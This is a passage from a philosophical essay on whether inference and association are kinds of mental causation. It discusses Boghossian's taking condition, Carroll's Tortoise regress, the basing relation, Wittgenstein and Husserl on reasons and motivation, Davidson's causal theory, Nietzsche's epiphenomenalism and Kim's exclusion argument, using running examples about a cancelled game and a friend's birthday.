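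This reply keeps associations but drops the claim that reasoning can't affect them. It could also explain almost any result unless it limits how quickly and how much reasoning can change associations. The experiments seem to me to show only that implicit attitudes are not purely associative. They don't bear on the link between "salt" and "pepper", which doesn't express an opinion that evidence could correct.

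### The taking condition

Boghossian thinks that a rule-governed step between beliefs is not enough for inference in the full sense. His example is a depressive who, whenever he judges "I am having so much fun", goes on to judge "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first judgement directly causes the second, but the depressive does not infer the second from the first.

Boghossian's explanation, which he takes from Frege, is that the depressive does not think his having fun supports the claim about suffering. Boghossian therefore proposes the taking condition: a person who infers takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. She may be wrong about the support, so the condition allows for bad reasoning.

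The condition would also explain why a mathematician is troubled to hear that her premises don't guarantee her conclusion, while a scientist may not be. They took their premises to give different kinds of support. And it would explain why nobody can simply infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem does follow from them, but an ordinary person can't see that without the long proof.

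Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that their built-in rules already account for most of this, since the rule for *modus ponens* plays a direct part in producing Nina's conclusion. They add a richer kind of inference to account for the rest. A logician who has persuaded herself that *modus ponens* is invalid would still pass from the rain to the cancelled game in her thinking, but she would disown the step. Nina, by contrast, would be willing to think "It is raining, therefore the game is cancelled", and they count this willingness as explicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion.

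### Achilles and the Tortoise

The taking condition seems to lead to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. But he does not accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs D, that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps.

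Adding the rule as another premise never gets anyone to the conclusion. Nina faces the same problem as Achilles if her taking is a belief that her premises support her conclusion and she has to reason from that belief, because she then needs another belief about how it supports the conclusion. Boghossian considers treating the belief as background rather than as a premise, but the two differ in that the conclusion rests on a premise and not on background, and resting on a premise is what he set out to explain. He also doubts that a child playing hide-and-seek has beliefs about what supports what, although she can work out where her friend is hiding.

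Nina might instead follow a rule. Boghossian gave the example of someone whose rule is to answer every email immediately. To follow it, she has to grasp the rule, notice that an email has arrived and infer that she must answer it. If following a rule requires an inference and every inference requires following a rule, nobody could ever begin to do either. Boghossian saw no way to explain rule-following in simpler terms, and he suggested that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

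Other philosophers reject the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees that unconscious processes could not satisfy it and concludes that it should be dropped. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for everything we ordinarily know by inference. Broome (2012) points to practical reasoning, in which a person who intends an end comes to intend the means. He argues that a belief that "I achieve the end" supports "I take the means" is not what makes this reasoning.

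But it would still be very strange for Nina to say, "It is raining, so the game is cancelled, but the rain is no reason to think so." Ulf Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) judges theories of inference by whether they explain this kind of absurdity, rather than by whether they meet the taking condition. Pavese's *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments* (2021) suggests that giving an argument always presupposes something. On this view, Nina's "so" may presuppose that the rain supports her conclusion without stating this as another premise, and Achilles went wrong by adding it as one.

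Boghossian's own solution, in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), is that a thinker needs no inference to get into the state of taking, because it simply strikes her that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. She also needs no further inference to act on it, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left doesn't have to reason from this intention as the ball arrives. In quick inferences like Nina's, Boghossian thinks the taking is tacit, like an experienced phone user's knowledge of how to unlock the phone.

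The tennis example answers Carroll well, but it also supports Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. If a general intention can guide a stroke without any inference, it is unclear why a built-in rule could not guide a thought. Boghossian's remaining argument is that we hold people responsible for reasoning badly, so inferring must be something they do and could have done otherwise. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to imagine someone who is neither distracted nor ill, attends to "p" and "if p then q", and decides not to conclude q.

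Mark Richard proposes that people are responsible for keeping a conclusion even if they did not control whether it occurred to them. Boghossian replies that deciding whether to keep it takes explicit reasoning. That is true, but it doesn't show that the original quick step contained a tacit judgement about whether the premises supported the conclusion.

### Causes that work by accident

Even if every inference has causes, something can cause a conclusion in the wrong way. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), the American philosopher Donald Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They would be reasons for letting go, and they cause his grip to loosen, but he does not let go for those reasons.

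The same can happen with beliefs. Nina believes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the game is cancelled. Before she draws the conclusion, the two beliefs upset her so much that she knocks her phone off the table. The screen lights up with a message from the club, "Game cancelled", and she believes it. Her two beliefs caused her to believe what follows from them, but she did not infer it from them.

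The depressive's first judgement caused his second directly, so requiring a more direct cause would not rule out his case. Adding the taking condition does not solve the problem either, as Boghossian admits, because the taking must also cause the conclusion in the right way. For example, Nina might notice that her premises support the conclusion and be so upset by this that she drops the phone.

A better test is to change the premises. Suppose Nina had believed that if it is raining, the game will move to Sunday, and suppose this had upset her just as much. She would still have dropped the phone, read the same message and believed that the game was cancelled. When she infers, however, a different conditional leads her to a different conclusion, because the premises bring about the conclusion through the way they are related and not merely by upsetting her.

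This test is not quite enough. Suppose Nina mutters her premises, and a logical friend in the next room calls out whatever follows from them. Her conclusions would change with her premises in the right way, but her friend would be doing the inferring. The sensitivity to structure has to be part of Nina's own thinking, and nobody has said precisely what that requires. The third condition on a bare inferential transition excludes the phone and the friend as intervening factors, but it doesn't specify which factors count as intervening and which are part of the inference.

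### What a belief is based on

What philosophers call the basing relation links a belief to the reasons for which someone holds it. Those reasons can change after the belief has formed. Nina may first believe that the game is off because of a rumour, then read the club's announcement confirming it and stop relying on the rumour. Her belief is now based on the announcement, although the rumour first caused it.

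On causal theories, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it in the right way. The best-known counterexample is Keith Lehrer's, from 1971. A lawyer has a client whom everyone thinks guilty of eight murders. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and after reading them he comes to believe that the client did not commit the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. The eighth murder was so horrible that nobody else can accept the argument, and the lawyer admits that he couldn't either without his faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows through the argument that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, although the argument neither caused nor sustains his belief.

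A person can think that a reason supports her belief without basing the belief on it. A mother may believe that her son is innocent because she can't bear to think otherwise, and sincerely cite an alibi that she has barely looked at. Even if the alibi is excellent and she thinks so, her belief isn't based on it. Some philosophers conclude that a belief can be based on a reason without being caused by it, and on one such view, the person only has to believe that the reason is a good one. That requirement is too weak, because the mother meets it.

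Boghossian makes a similar objection to the suggestion that a person's reasons are those she would give if asked. Her answer may be good evidence of her reasons, but it can't make them her reasons, because a reason for which she believes something must have helped cause the belief.

Causal theorists can say that the lawyer has an excellent argument but that his belief isn't based on it. He would go on believing if he lost the argument, and he would stop if he lost his faith in the cards. This seems the better description. It also explains why the case is tempting. A jury could learn from him that the client is innocent and would have no reason to care about the cards, even though his own belief depends on them.

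### Is inference a kind of causation?

In the 2018 paper, Boghossian distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions, from an inference, which is a movement of thought in a particular person. If Nina's premises had made no difference to whether she came to believe the conclusion, she would have had three beliefs but made no inference. Inferring is one way thoughts cause other thoughts, unless, as some philosophers maintain, the idea of a cause does not apply to reasons at all.

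One thought can also cause another by association, so Nina's and Clare's thoughts both have causes, but the causes work differently. Nina's conclusion depends on how the premises fit together, while Clare's depends on how often rain and cancelled games have come together in the past. For quick inferences, this difference seems to be enough to separate inference from association, without adding anything to the cause. Deliberate reasoning often includes more, since a person checking a proof asks whether each line supports the next. Her answer then becomes another cause of her conclusion, and it too has to work through its content rather than through a side effect such as making her drop the phone.

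The woman who worked out that Ann's birthday was two days away passes the test of changing a premise. If she had thought today was 11 March, she would have concluded that Ann's birthday was tomorrow, even though nothing in her past had linked the two thoughts.

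## Do reasons and meanings belong in a causal account at all?

When Nina hears the rain and concludes that the game is cancelled, changing one of her premises would change her conclusion. Some philosophers accept this but still think that causal language fails to describe how her thoughts are connected. They say that the rain is her reason, and that a reason supports a conclusion rather than causing it. On their view, "because" means something different in "she thinks so because it is raining" than in "the bridge fell because it was cracked".

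### The argument from abstract contents

One argument for this view starts from the fact that Nina's conclusion follows from her premises. This is a relation between the contents of her thoughts, or propositions. Frege held that propositions are timeless. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, came to a similar view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* traces to Hermann Lotze and especially Bernard Bolzano. Something with no place or date can't cause anything, so on this argument the connection between Nina's premises and her conclusion isn't causal.

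This shows at most that propositions are not causes; thought events still can be. *Two Orders of Things* (Queloz 2017) gives an example of how easily the two get confused. Virgil says of a crew in a boat race that they can win because they think they can, as if a proposition had made itself true. Believing the proposition helped the crew, perhaps because they rowed harder, but the proposition itself had no effect.

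A defender of the argument can answer that meaning no longer has a causal role in this account. The American philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that a soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but that the meaning of the words she is singing does not help to break it. Perhaps Nina's thought causes her conclusion in the same way, and its content makes no difference.

But the fact that contents are abstract is no reason to think so. A key opens a lock because of its shape, even though the shape, as something many keys can share, has no location either. Likewise, the content of Nina's thought can matter even if a proposition doesn't push anything. The glass would still break if the soprano sang different words. But Nina would not have concluded that the game was cancelled if she had thought it was dry outside, so the content of her thought matters as the key's shape does.

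However, nobody can change what Nina thinks while leaving everything else in her brain as it was, whereas the soprano can change her words and hold the same note. The difference might therefore be due to something in the brain that goes with the content. Some of the content may also have no effect on what she thinks next. Suppose a woman in another town has a different friend called Ann, also born on 12 March, and both women work out on 10 March that Ann's birthday is two days away. Their thoughts differ in content because they are about different people, but the arithmetic is the same for either Ann.

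### Wittgenstein on reasons and causes

Wittgenstein gives a different argument in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34. He imagines showing someone a colour sample, telling him that it is called "red", and later ordering him to paint a red patch. When asked why he chose that colour, the man can give a reason by pointing to the sample, saying that it was called red, and showing that the patch matches it. He can also answer with a cause, Wittgenstein says, by explaining that he once saw the colour while hearing the word, so that it now always comes to mind when he hears "red".

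For Wittgenstein, a claim about what caused an action is a hypothesis, which is well founded if repeated experience shows that such actions regularly follow certain conditions. A person can state their reason for acting without such evidence. Wittgenstein compares giving a reason to showing the calculation that led to a result. He thinks we confuse reasons with causes because we use "why?" to ask for either. Because people seem to know their motives immediately, we are also tempted to think of a motive as a cause "seen from the inside".

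A reason shows a way to reach what someone did or said, but he need not have gone that way himself. The man may have painted the patch automatically and looked at the sample only when Wittgenstein questioned him, yet he can still justify his choice by pointing to the sample. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about someone who has to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 and writes 1, 4, 9, 16. These answers fit the rule for squaring, but they also fit any number of other rules. In Wittgenstein's sense, the rule was involved only if the person used some expression of it, such as by first writing it in algebra.

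"What made you think of that?" is therefore two questions, one about reasons and one about causes, and a good answer to one may be a bad answer to the other. Suppose a friend asks the thinker what made her think that Ann's birthday is two days away, and she says that today is the 10th and the birthday is on the 12th. This justifies what she thinks, even if she actually read "two days to go" on a note and did no arithmetic. If the friend asks what made her think of the birthday at all, she says that she had been wondering about Ann. This doesn't justify the thought, and it doesn't need to, because a birthday can come to mind without a reason. Her answer can only give a cause, so by the test in the *Blue Book* it ought to be a hypothesis.

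That seems too strict, since she answers at once, without experiments. In other notes that Queloz quotes, Wittgenstein relaxes the test. In his example, someone gives a start and, when asked why, says he saw a light. Wittgenstein accepts that people use the word "cause" in such cases, where nobody has made experiments or collected statistics. Anscombe's mental causes, which include most reminders, are also of this kind.

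### Why reasons come to an end

Nina can defend her conclusion by saying that it is raining, and defend that by saying that she hears rain on the roof. If someone then asks why the sound of rain is a reason to think it is raining, she will soon have nothing to add. Queloz (2016), in *Wittgenstein on the Chain of Reasons*, explains why Wittgenstein doesn't regard this as a failure. Something counts as a reason only within a practice of asking for reasons and accepting some answers, and nobody can justify the whole practice from outside it. When someone asks why past experience is a reason for expecting anything, Wittgenstein replies that this is simply what we call a reason. He adds that a child who has been burned fears fire, offering the burn as a cause of the child's expectation rather than a justification for it.

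He thinks the idea of an endless chain of reasons comes from confusing what is possible with what is actual. You could have reached any spot from another one ten yards away, but it doesn't follow that you have been walking forever. Similarly, a street has a last house even though people can always build another one after it.

Wittgenstein also thought that the links in a chain must hold each other directly. If two things always needed a third to connect them, the third would need connecting too, and nothing would ever connect with anything. The Tortoise traps Achilles in this regress by asking for one more premise at every step. On Queloz's reading, people join a reason to a conclusion by reasoning from one to the other and accepting such reasoning from others, not by adding a further premise.

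Causes usually go back further than reasons. One can trace Nina's conclusion to her ears, her schooling and the weather over the Atlantic. But this doesn't show that her reasons are not causes, because they could be the part of a longer causal chain that she is able to defend.

### The reason and the believing

Queloz also finds more direct arguments in Wittgenstein for separating reasons from causes. One is that people can only conjecture the causes of what they do, but they know their reasons with certainty. Put like that, it is a bad argument. Nina may be certain who her brother is and not know who the masked man at a party is, but the masked man may still be her brother.

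Queloz thinks Wittgenstein's point was that we call something a person's reason because she sincerely gives it as her reason, not that people feel sure of their reasons. Wittgenstein imagines a man who always guesses correctly what Wittgenstein is saying to himself. Whether a guess is correct depends on what Wittgenstein truthfully says he was thinking. Queloz infers that even a perfect brain scan could not ordinarily show that people are wrong about their reasons, though he makes exceptions for people who are insincere or deceive themselves.

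The exceptions are hard to explain without causes. Suppose a reviewer sincerely says she thinks a book is poor because its argument is weak, but she made up her mind when she saw her rival's name on the cover. To call her self-deceived, we need some idea, apart from her own account, of what led her to her opinion. Queloz says the wider context makes something a case of self-deception, but it is hard to see what in that context would matter except evidence about what influenced her.

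Another argument rests on the difference between what someone believes and the fact that they believe it. Wittgenstein says that if a man comes to believe a theory after taking clear soup, the soup is a cause of his belief and not a reason for it. When we ask for his reason, we expect to hear something else that he believes. To show that the difference matters in practice, Queloz borrows John Hyman's case of a man who believes that the security services are following him. The fact that they were following him would be a reason to take a different route home, while the fact that he believes it may be a reason to see a doctor.

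The remaining argument is about justification. Friedrich Waismann, who worked with Wittgenstein in the early 1930s, describes a train driver who stops at a red light and explains that the signal means "stop". The cause may have been a habit or reflex he knows nothing about, but the rule, unlike the habit, justifies his stopping.

Both points are correct, and both are compatible with a causal account. Nina's reason is that it is raining, but her believing that it is raining can still cause her to draw the conclusion. Queloz accepts this distinction. He concludes that Wittgenstein's arguments count against the claim that reasons *are* causes, but do not rule out the claim that explaining what someone did or thought by giving her reasons is a special kind of causal explanation.

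### Husserl on motivation and awakening

Phenomenology tries to describe experience as the person has it. In the second volume of his *Ideas*, which he began in 1912, Husserl makes motivation the basic law of mental life. One experience motivates another when, from the person's own point of view, the second comes about because of the first. Motivation can be rational, as when Nina's belief about the rain leads her to her conclusion, or passive and associative, as when rain reminds Clare of cancelled games. Husserl thus counts association, like reasoning, as motivation, whereas Wittgenstein counted a colour that comes to mind through training as the effect of a cause.

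Motivation depends on how things appear to someone. Suppose the thinker sees a stranger on a bus, takes her for Ann, and remembers the birthday. The light that reaches the thinker's eyes comes from a stranger, but in the thinker's experience, Ann reminds her of the birthday. A description of only light and nerves would omit that she takes the stranger for Ann, the fact that makes the step from seeing to remembering understandable.

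*Experience and Judgment* (1939) applies this to association. Husserl thinks that one thing awakens another and that we experience the two in these roles. The birthday comes to mind as something that Ann has called up, whereas the numb foot merely came after the thought of her. In *The accomplishment of affective awakening and reproductive association*, Husserl also distinguishes awakening something already present to consciousness from awakening something concealed. A church bell may make someone notice a second bell that she was already faintly hearing, but the birthday had not been in consciousness at all.

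A count of how often one thought follows another would not record this sense that one thought called up the other. ACT-R's equation also leaves it out, because the birthday's activation rises by the same amount whether or not the thinker has any sense of where the thought came from.

In *Primordial phenomena and forms of order within passive synthesis*, a text from his lectures, Husserl says that by "association" he does not mean the "objective, psychophysical causality" that psychologists mean. His method sets aside all questions about physical causes, but he does not deny that psychologists can study the causes of association. Similarly, a music critic can describe how one chord leads to the next without denying that a piano's hammers produce the sound by striking its strings.

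However, the experience of awakening can mislead us about causes, as it would if the song in the café had produced both thoughts. In *Is Causality Admissible in Phenomenology?*, Kirsberg (2023) raises a different objection to Husserl. He argues that Husserl was wrong to confine natural causality to the empirical world and confused causality with logical and psychological connections.

This objection depends partly on what we mean by a cause. If only physical processes can be causes, then by definition motivation is not causal. But if a cause is something we could intervene on to change its effect, we can ask whether a thought that seems to awaken another also causes it, though describing the experience more carefully won't tell us.

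### Davidson's "because"

By the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that reasons for action could not be causes. They would have denied even that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of his kneeling, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will* (Candlish and Damnjanovic, 2013). Candlish and Damnjanovic hold Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" mainly responsible for overturning this consensus.

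Davidson observed that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise would help, and exercises. All this could be true even if he were exercising only to keep a friend company. Davidson holds that when we say he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, we add a causal claim. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) presents his main argument as being that there is no real alternative. His opponents said that a reason makes sense of an action by justifying it, but the wish to lose weight would justify the exercise even if the man exercised only to keep his friend company.

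The argument works for thoughts too. Suppose that Nina also heard last night that the visiting team's bus has broken down, and believes that if the visitors can't come, the game is cancelled. She has not yet put these two beliefs together when she wakes, hears the rain and concludes that there will be no game. She reached that conclusion from her beliefs about the rain, not from those about the bus. Yet she holds both pairs of beliefs, either pair is enough to support the conclusion, and she would accept either as a good reason.

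A list of her beliefs and what follows from them can't capture the difference. We also can't say that she wouldn't have reached the conclusion without the rain, because on a dry morning she might have remembered the bus a minute later. But if the bus never crosses her mind and we change only what she believes about the weather, she doesn't reach the conclusion. If we had instead removed her belief about the bus during the night, her thoughts that morning would have been the same. "Because" marks this kind of difference, which is a difference in causes.

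Davidson also answered the objections that had made the older view popular. Abraham Melden had argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, while a reason is logically connected with what it is a reason for. Davidson replied that causation holds between events however we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. So Nina's premises can entail her conclusion, and her thinking the premises can also cause her to think the conclusion.

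Others objected that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want to lose weight will exercise, or that people who wonder about a friend will think of her birthday. Davidson agreed that some law must cover a cause and its effect, but thought it may describe them in quite different terms from the ones we use. In his example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper on Tuesday causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another on Wednesday. No one expects a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. The laws covering reasons and actions might be stated in neurological terms.

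### Other accounts of "because"

Davidson's opponents need to explain, without mentioning causes, what makes one of a person's reasons the one they actually acted on or reasoned from. Melden appealed to context. When a driver raises his arm before a turn, we understand the movement as a signal, given the road, the rules and what the driver knows. But in the same context he might have raised his arm to wave to a friend. In Nina's case, the rain and the broken-down bus fit the context equally well.

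Another answer, from Queloz's reading of Wittgenstein, is that a person who gives her reason makes a connection instead of reporting one. If Nina says "because it's raining", she commits herself to the rain as her reason, and others can hold her to it. People do this, and it helps explain why we normally settle what someone's reason was by asking her. But if Nina falls asleep again before anyone can ask, it still seems true that she drew her conclusion from the rain. We can't substitute the answer she would have given, because she might have remembered the bus when asked and mentioned that instead.

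Some philosophers appeal to purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that acting with an intention is directed towards a goal in a way that does not reduce to causal guidance by reasons. Margolis (1991), in *Farewell to Davidson's theory of action*, calls Davidson's theory untenable and argues that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright restored an option Davidson had opposed. Nina may well have had a purpose, such as finding out whether she could stay in bed, but she would have had the same purpose if she had reasoned from the bus.

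A better answer uses Wittgenstein's own distinction between the way someone actually went and a way she could have gone. The thought of rain was a step in Nina's actual reasoning. This is true whether or not anyone asks her, and it doesn't seem to require a hidden process. If she had reasoned on paper, we could read the steps she took.

The difficulty arises when someone considers both arguments. Suppose a juror goes through the fingerprint evidence without managing to follow it, then goes through the alibi evidence and decides that the defendant is innocent. She considered both arguments before reaching her verdict, and they might take up equal space in a transcript of her thoughts, but she reasoned only from the alibi. In some cases a person may have relied on both arguments, or nothing may settle which one she relied on. This is not such a case, so "the way she went" must mean more than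 the order of her thoughts. It is difficult to say what more it means without saying that only the alibi argument led her to her verdict.

Davidson's account has a gap too. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope, and this wish unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The example shows that a reason must cause an action in the right way, and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. In part it does, since nobody has said exactly what the right way is. The gap shows that causation is not enough, but it doesn't show that a person could reason from a belief that made no difference to her conclusion.

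The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called the causal view dominant in 2009, but philosophers still disagree about what sort of causes beliefs are. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer made it hard to see what role the agent's own reasons play, and proposes a "minimal and formal" account that keeps them. Davidson later denied that beliefs are "little entities lodged in the brain". He said we ascribe them to a person as a whole, and that speaking of them as causes and effects extends a metaphor. Queloz therefore thinks Davidson was closer to Wittgenstein than to many of his own followers.

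Davidson's reply about laws also leaves a problem for his own side. If the law that covers Nina's two thoughts refers only to neurons, it is not obvious what the content of the thoughts, rain and a game, contributed to one causing the other.

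## Do unconscious brain processes do all the causing?

If the laws that connect Nina's thoughts are only about neurons, perhaps the neurons do all the causing. On this view, Nina's wondering about Ann and her thought of the birthday both have causes but no effects.

### Nietzsche's denial

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche took a view like this in a notebook of 1885, partly translated in *Writings from the Late Notebooks*. He wrote that feeling, willing and thinking show him only outcomes, whose causes he does not know. He thought it was probably an illusion that each outcome comes from the one before. He denied that one psychological phenomenon directly causes another, and added that "the true world of causes is hidden from us".

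Riccardi, in *Nietzsche on the Superficiality of Consciousness*, cites a similar note from about 1887, in which Nietzsche says that the order of thoughts and feelings in consciousness only appears to be causal. Chouraqui (2018) points out in *On the place of consciousness within the will to power* that other notes call consciousness a "symptom" or a "sign". Successive thoughts would then be signs of changes that we don't perceive, just as a child's fever on Monday and rash on Wednesday may both be signs of measles, without the fever causing the rash.

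Nietzsche supports his denial by pointing to how much goes on without our awareness. His example is a skilled writer, who unconsciously weighs syllables, thinks ahead and matches sound to meaning, all at the same time.

Nietzsche never published these notes, and he was often trying out ideas in them. After writing that conscious thinking serves a much more comprehensive kind of thinking, he adds, "Really?" But he makes related claims in his books. In *The Gay Science* he says that we could think, feel, will and remember without any of it entering consciousness, and in *Twilight of the Idols* he rejects the idea of consciousness as a cause. Chouraqui observes, however, that Nietzsche also calls ideas "hammers" and expects them to change people. Brian Leiter, a philosopher who writes on Nietzsche, finds support in the texts both for reading conscious states as mere symptoms and for reading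 them as intermediate causes in a chain that neither starts nor ends with them.

Riccardi explains Nietzsche's view with a series of six unconscious mental states, M1 to M6, in which each state causes the next. Only M3 and M5 become conscious. A person who looks inward finds only these two, so she thinks M3 caused M5 directly. In our example, M3 could be wondering about Ann, M4 an unnoticed check of the date, and M5 the thought of the birthday.

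In this model, whether the wondering caused the thought of the birthday depends on what we count as the wondering. If it is M3 itself, which happened to become conscious, then it caused the later thought by way of M4. The thinker is wrong only to think that the link was direct and that being conscious of M3 made a difference. If the wondering is instead a separate conscious state that M3 produces, it causes nothing, and M3 is a common cause of both conscious thoughts.

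Riccardi attributes to Nietzsche a weak form of epiphenomenalism, the view that something is produced by a process but has no effect on what follows. In the weak form, a mental state has the same effects whether or not it becomes conscious, which would still allow one thought to cause another. In *Inner opacity. Nietzsche on Introspection and Agency*, Riccardi goes further and argues that, for Nietzsche, conscious beliefs and desires really occur but lack the causal power we credit them with.

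Fowles (2022), in an identically titled review of Riccardi's *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, points out that anger can affect what someone does even when she isn't thinking the words "I am angry". Opponents of epiphenomenalism can agree with that. Fowles accepts that Nietzsche denied direct causal connections between conscious thoughts, but he is not persuaded that Nietzsche thought conscious thoughts never contribute to actions, even indirectly. In the 1885 note, too, Nietzsche denies only that one thought *directly* causes another.

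### Unconscious causes, common causes and no effects

Three claims each need their own evidence, though it is easy to slide from one to the next: that some causes of thoughts are unconscious, that conscious thoughts share an unconscious common cause, and that conscious thoughts have no effects.

Some causes of thoughts are almost certainly unconscious. The thinker in the café did not notice the song, and people who had just read "If there's a 3 then there's an 8" were quicker to process an 8 after a 3 they did not consciously see. But an unconscious cause can produce a conscious thought that then causes another. The song may have made the thinker wonder about Ann, and the wondering may then have brought the birthday to mind.

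Nietzsche's observation in *The Gay Science* that most of our mental life could go on without consciousness also doesn't show that unconscious processes do all the causing. A woman who usually walks to work could walk every day, but when she takes the bus, the bus gets her there.

Showing that the two thoughts had a common cause and that neither caused the other requires evidence that a third factor produced both and that the wondering did not help bring the birthday to mind. A background concern with Ann could be the main cause of the birthday thought while the wondering also contributed a little. Even if the wondering contributed nothing to that thought, it could have had other effects, such as making the thinker ring Ann's sister. So a common cause of the two thoughts would not make either of them epiphenomenal.

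The claim that conscious thoughts have no effects at all is much stronger. In *Are We Automata?* (1879), James wrote that everyone now knew the "conscious automaton" theory, which the biologist Thomas Huxley had publicised in a lecture in Belfast. On this theory, we are purely material machines in everything we outwardly do. Huxley compared consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which the engine produces but which does not help to drive it.

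One objection to epiphenomenalism is that people talk about their thoughts. If the thinker's wondering about Ann had no effects, it did not help cause her to say "I was wondering about Ann". Something in her brain caused the remark, which was true only because her brain also produced the wondering. An epiphenomenalist can accept this, since the remark and the wondering can both be reliable signs of the same brain process, just as a train's whistle and its motion can both be reliable signs of steam. But he must still explain how he came to write about conscious thoughts if no conscious thought ever influenced what he wrote.

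### Anomalous monism and the exclusion argument

The most influential argument for leaving thoughts nothing to do concerns how any thought is related to the brain, so it doesn't depend on finding hidden causes in particular cases. Its target includes positions like the one Davidson set out in "Mental Events" (1970). He reasoned as follows:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. For example, seeing a calendar can make someone think of a birthday, and the thought can make her pick up the phone.
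2. Where one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. No strict law covers events described in mental terms.
4. So the law must cover the mental event under a physical description, which means that the mental event is also a physical event.

Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is "monism" because there is only one kind of event, and "anomalous" because no strict laws apply to events described in mental terms. Wondering about Ann is an event in the thinker's brain, and it can cause the thought of the birthday just as one brain event can cause another.

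Critics replied that the event might have its effects only because of its physical properties, just as a soprano's note breaks a glass whatever she is singing about. Davidson answered in 1993 that events cause other events, but not "as mental" or "as physical". He added that mental properties do make a difference, since an event could not have had different mental properties without differing physically. This reply is promising but needs an account of what it means to make a difference.

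The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the criticism into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Let A be the wondering, B the thought of the birthday, and P and Q the brain states that underlie them. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. A depends on P, and B depends on Q. Whenever P occurs, so does A, and whenever Q occurs, so does B.
2. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, P is enough to bring about Q.
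3. A is not the same thing as P, because other brain states could also underlie wondering about Ann.
4. If P is enough to bring about Q, nothing else at that time also causes Q, unless Q has two independent causes, like a death when two gunmen fire at the same moment.
5. A and P are not independent causes of this kind, because A depends on P.
6. So A does not cause Q. And since B occurs only because Q does, A does not cause B either.

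If the brain state underlying the wondering was enough to cause the thought of the birthday, what did the wondering itself contribute?

Kim used the argument against philosophers who say that everything mental depends on the brain but that mental properties are not physical. For most thoughts, including beliefs and desires, he rejected premise 3. He held that such a thought is whatever brain state plays a certain role, and so has all the effects of that brain state. He was less confident about the felt quality of experiences such as pain.

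One objection is that the argument applies too widely. A pattern of firing neurons depends on molecules, so by the same reasoning the molecules may do all the causing. Kim replied that a whole brain has causal powers that none of its molecules has, while a thought and its underlying brain state belong to the same whole. But the pattern of firing also depends on how all the molecules are arranged, and many arrangements could underlie the same pattern, which was the reason for distinguishing A from P.

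### Making a difference at the right level

Another reply questions premise 4, the claim that a sufficient cause excludes others. The philosopher of science James Woodward holds that a cause is something we could intervene on to change its effect. Christian List and Peter Menzies applied a similar idea to the exclusion argument in 2009. On their account, A makes a difference to B if B occurs when A does and would not occur without A. A brain state can be enough to cause B without making a difference to B in this sense.

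Suppose, as a gross simplification, that the relevant part of the thinker's brain has five cells, each either firing or silent, which gives 32 possible patterns. She wonders about Ann whenever at least three cells are firing, which happens in 16 of the patterns. Those 16 patterns, and no others, lead to the thought of the birthday.

On this occasion, cells 1 to 4 are firing and cell 5 is silent. This exact pattern is enough to bring about the thought of the birthday. But if any one cell had been different, three or five cells would have been firing, and she would still have wondered about Ann and thought of the birthday. So whether she thinks of the birthday depends on whether the pattern is one of the 16 in which she wonders about Ann, not on which of the 16 it is. "She was wondering about Ann" is therefore a better answer to what made her think of the birthday than a list of which cells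 were firing.

List and Menzies found that exclusion can work in either direction. Suppose the birthday comes to mind only when at least three cells are firing and cell 5 is silent. Only 5 of the 16 patterns now lead to the birthday. The thinker could easily have wondered about Ann without then thinking of the birthday, so the narrower condition, which includes the silence of cell 5, is the difference-maker. Whether the thought or something more detailed in the brain makes the difference therefore depends on the facts, and philosophers can't settle it in advance.

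Even then, Woodward would not need to call the wondering idle. If we made her wonder about Ann by setting her brain at random to one of the 16 patterns, she would think of the birthday about 31 per cent of the time, and never if we prevented the wondering. But the effect would depend on how we made her wonder. He compares such cases with total cholesterol, which combines a kind that raises the risk of heart disease with another that was thought to lower it. We can't say what raising someone's total cholesterol would do until we know which kind we are raising.

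Kim could object that a cause has to produce its effect, not merely make a difference to it, and that only P does that. This is a serious disagreement about what causation is. But someone who asks whether wondering about Ann led to the thought of the birthday usually wants to know what would have happened without the wondering. The five cells show how that question can have an answer even if every step takes place in the brain.

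### Changing the thought without changing the brain

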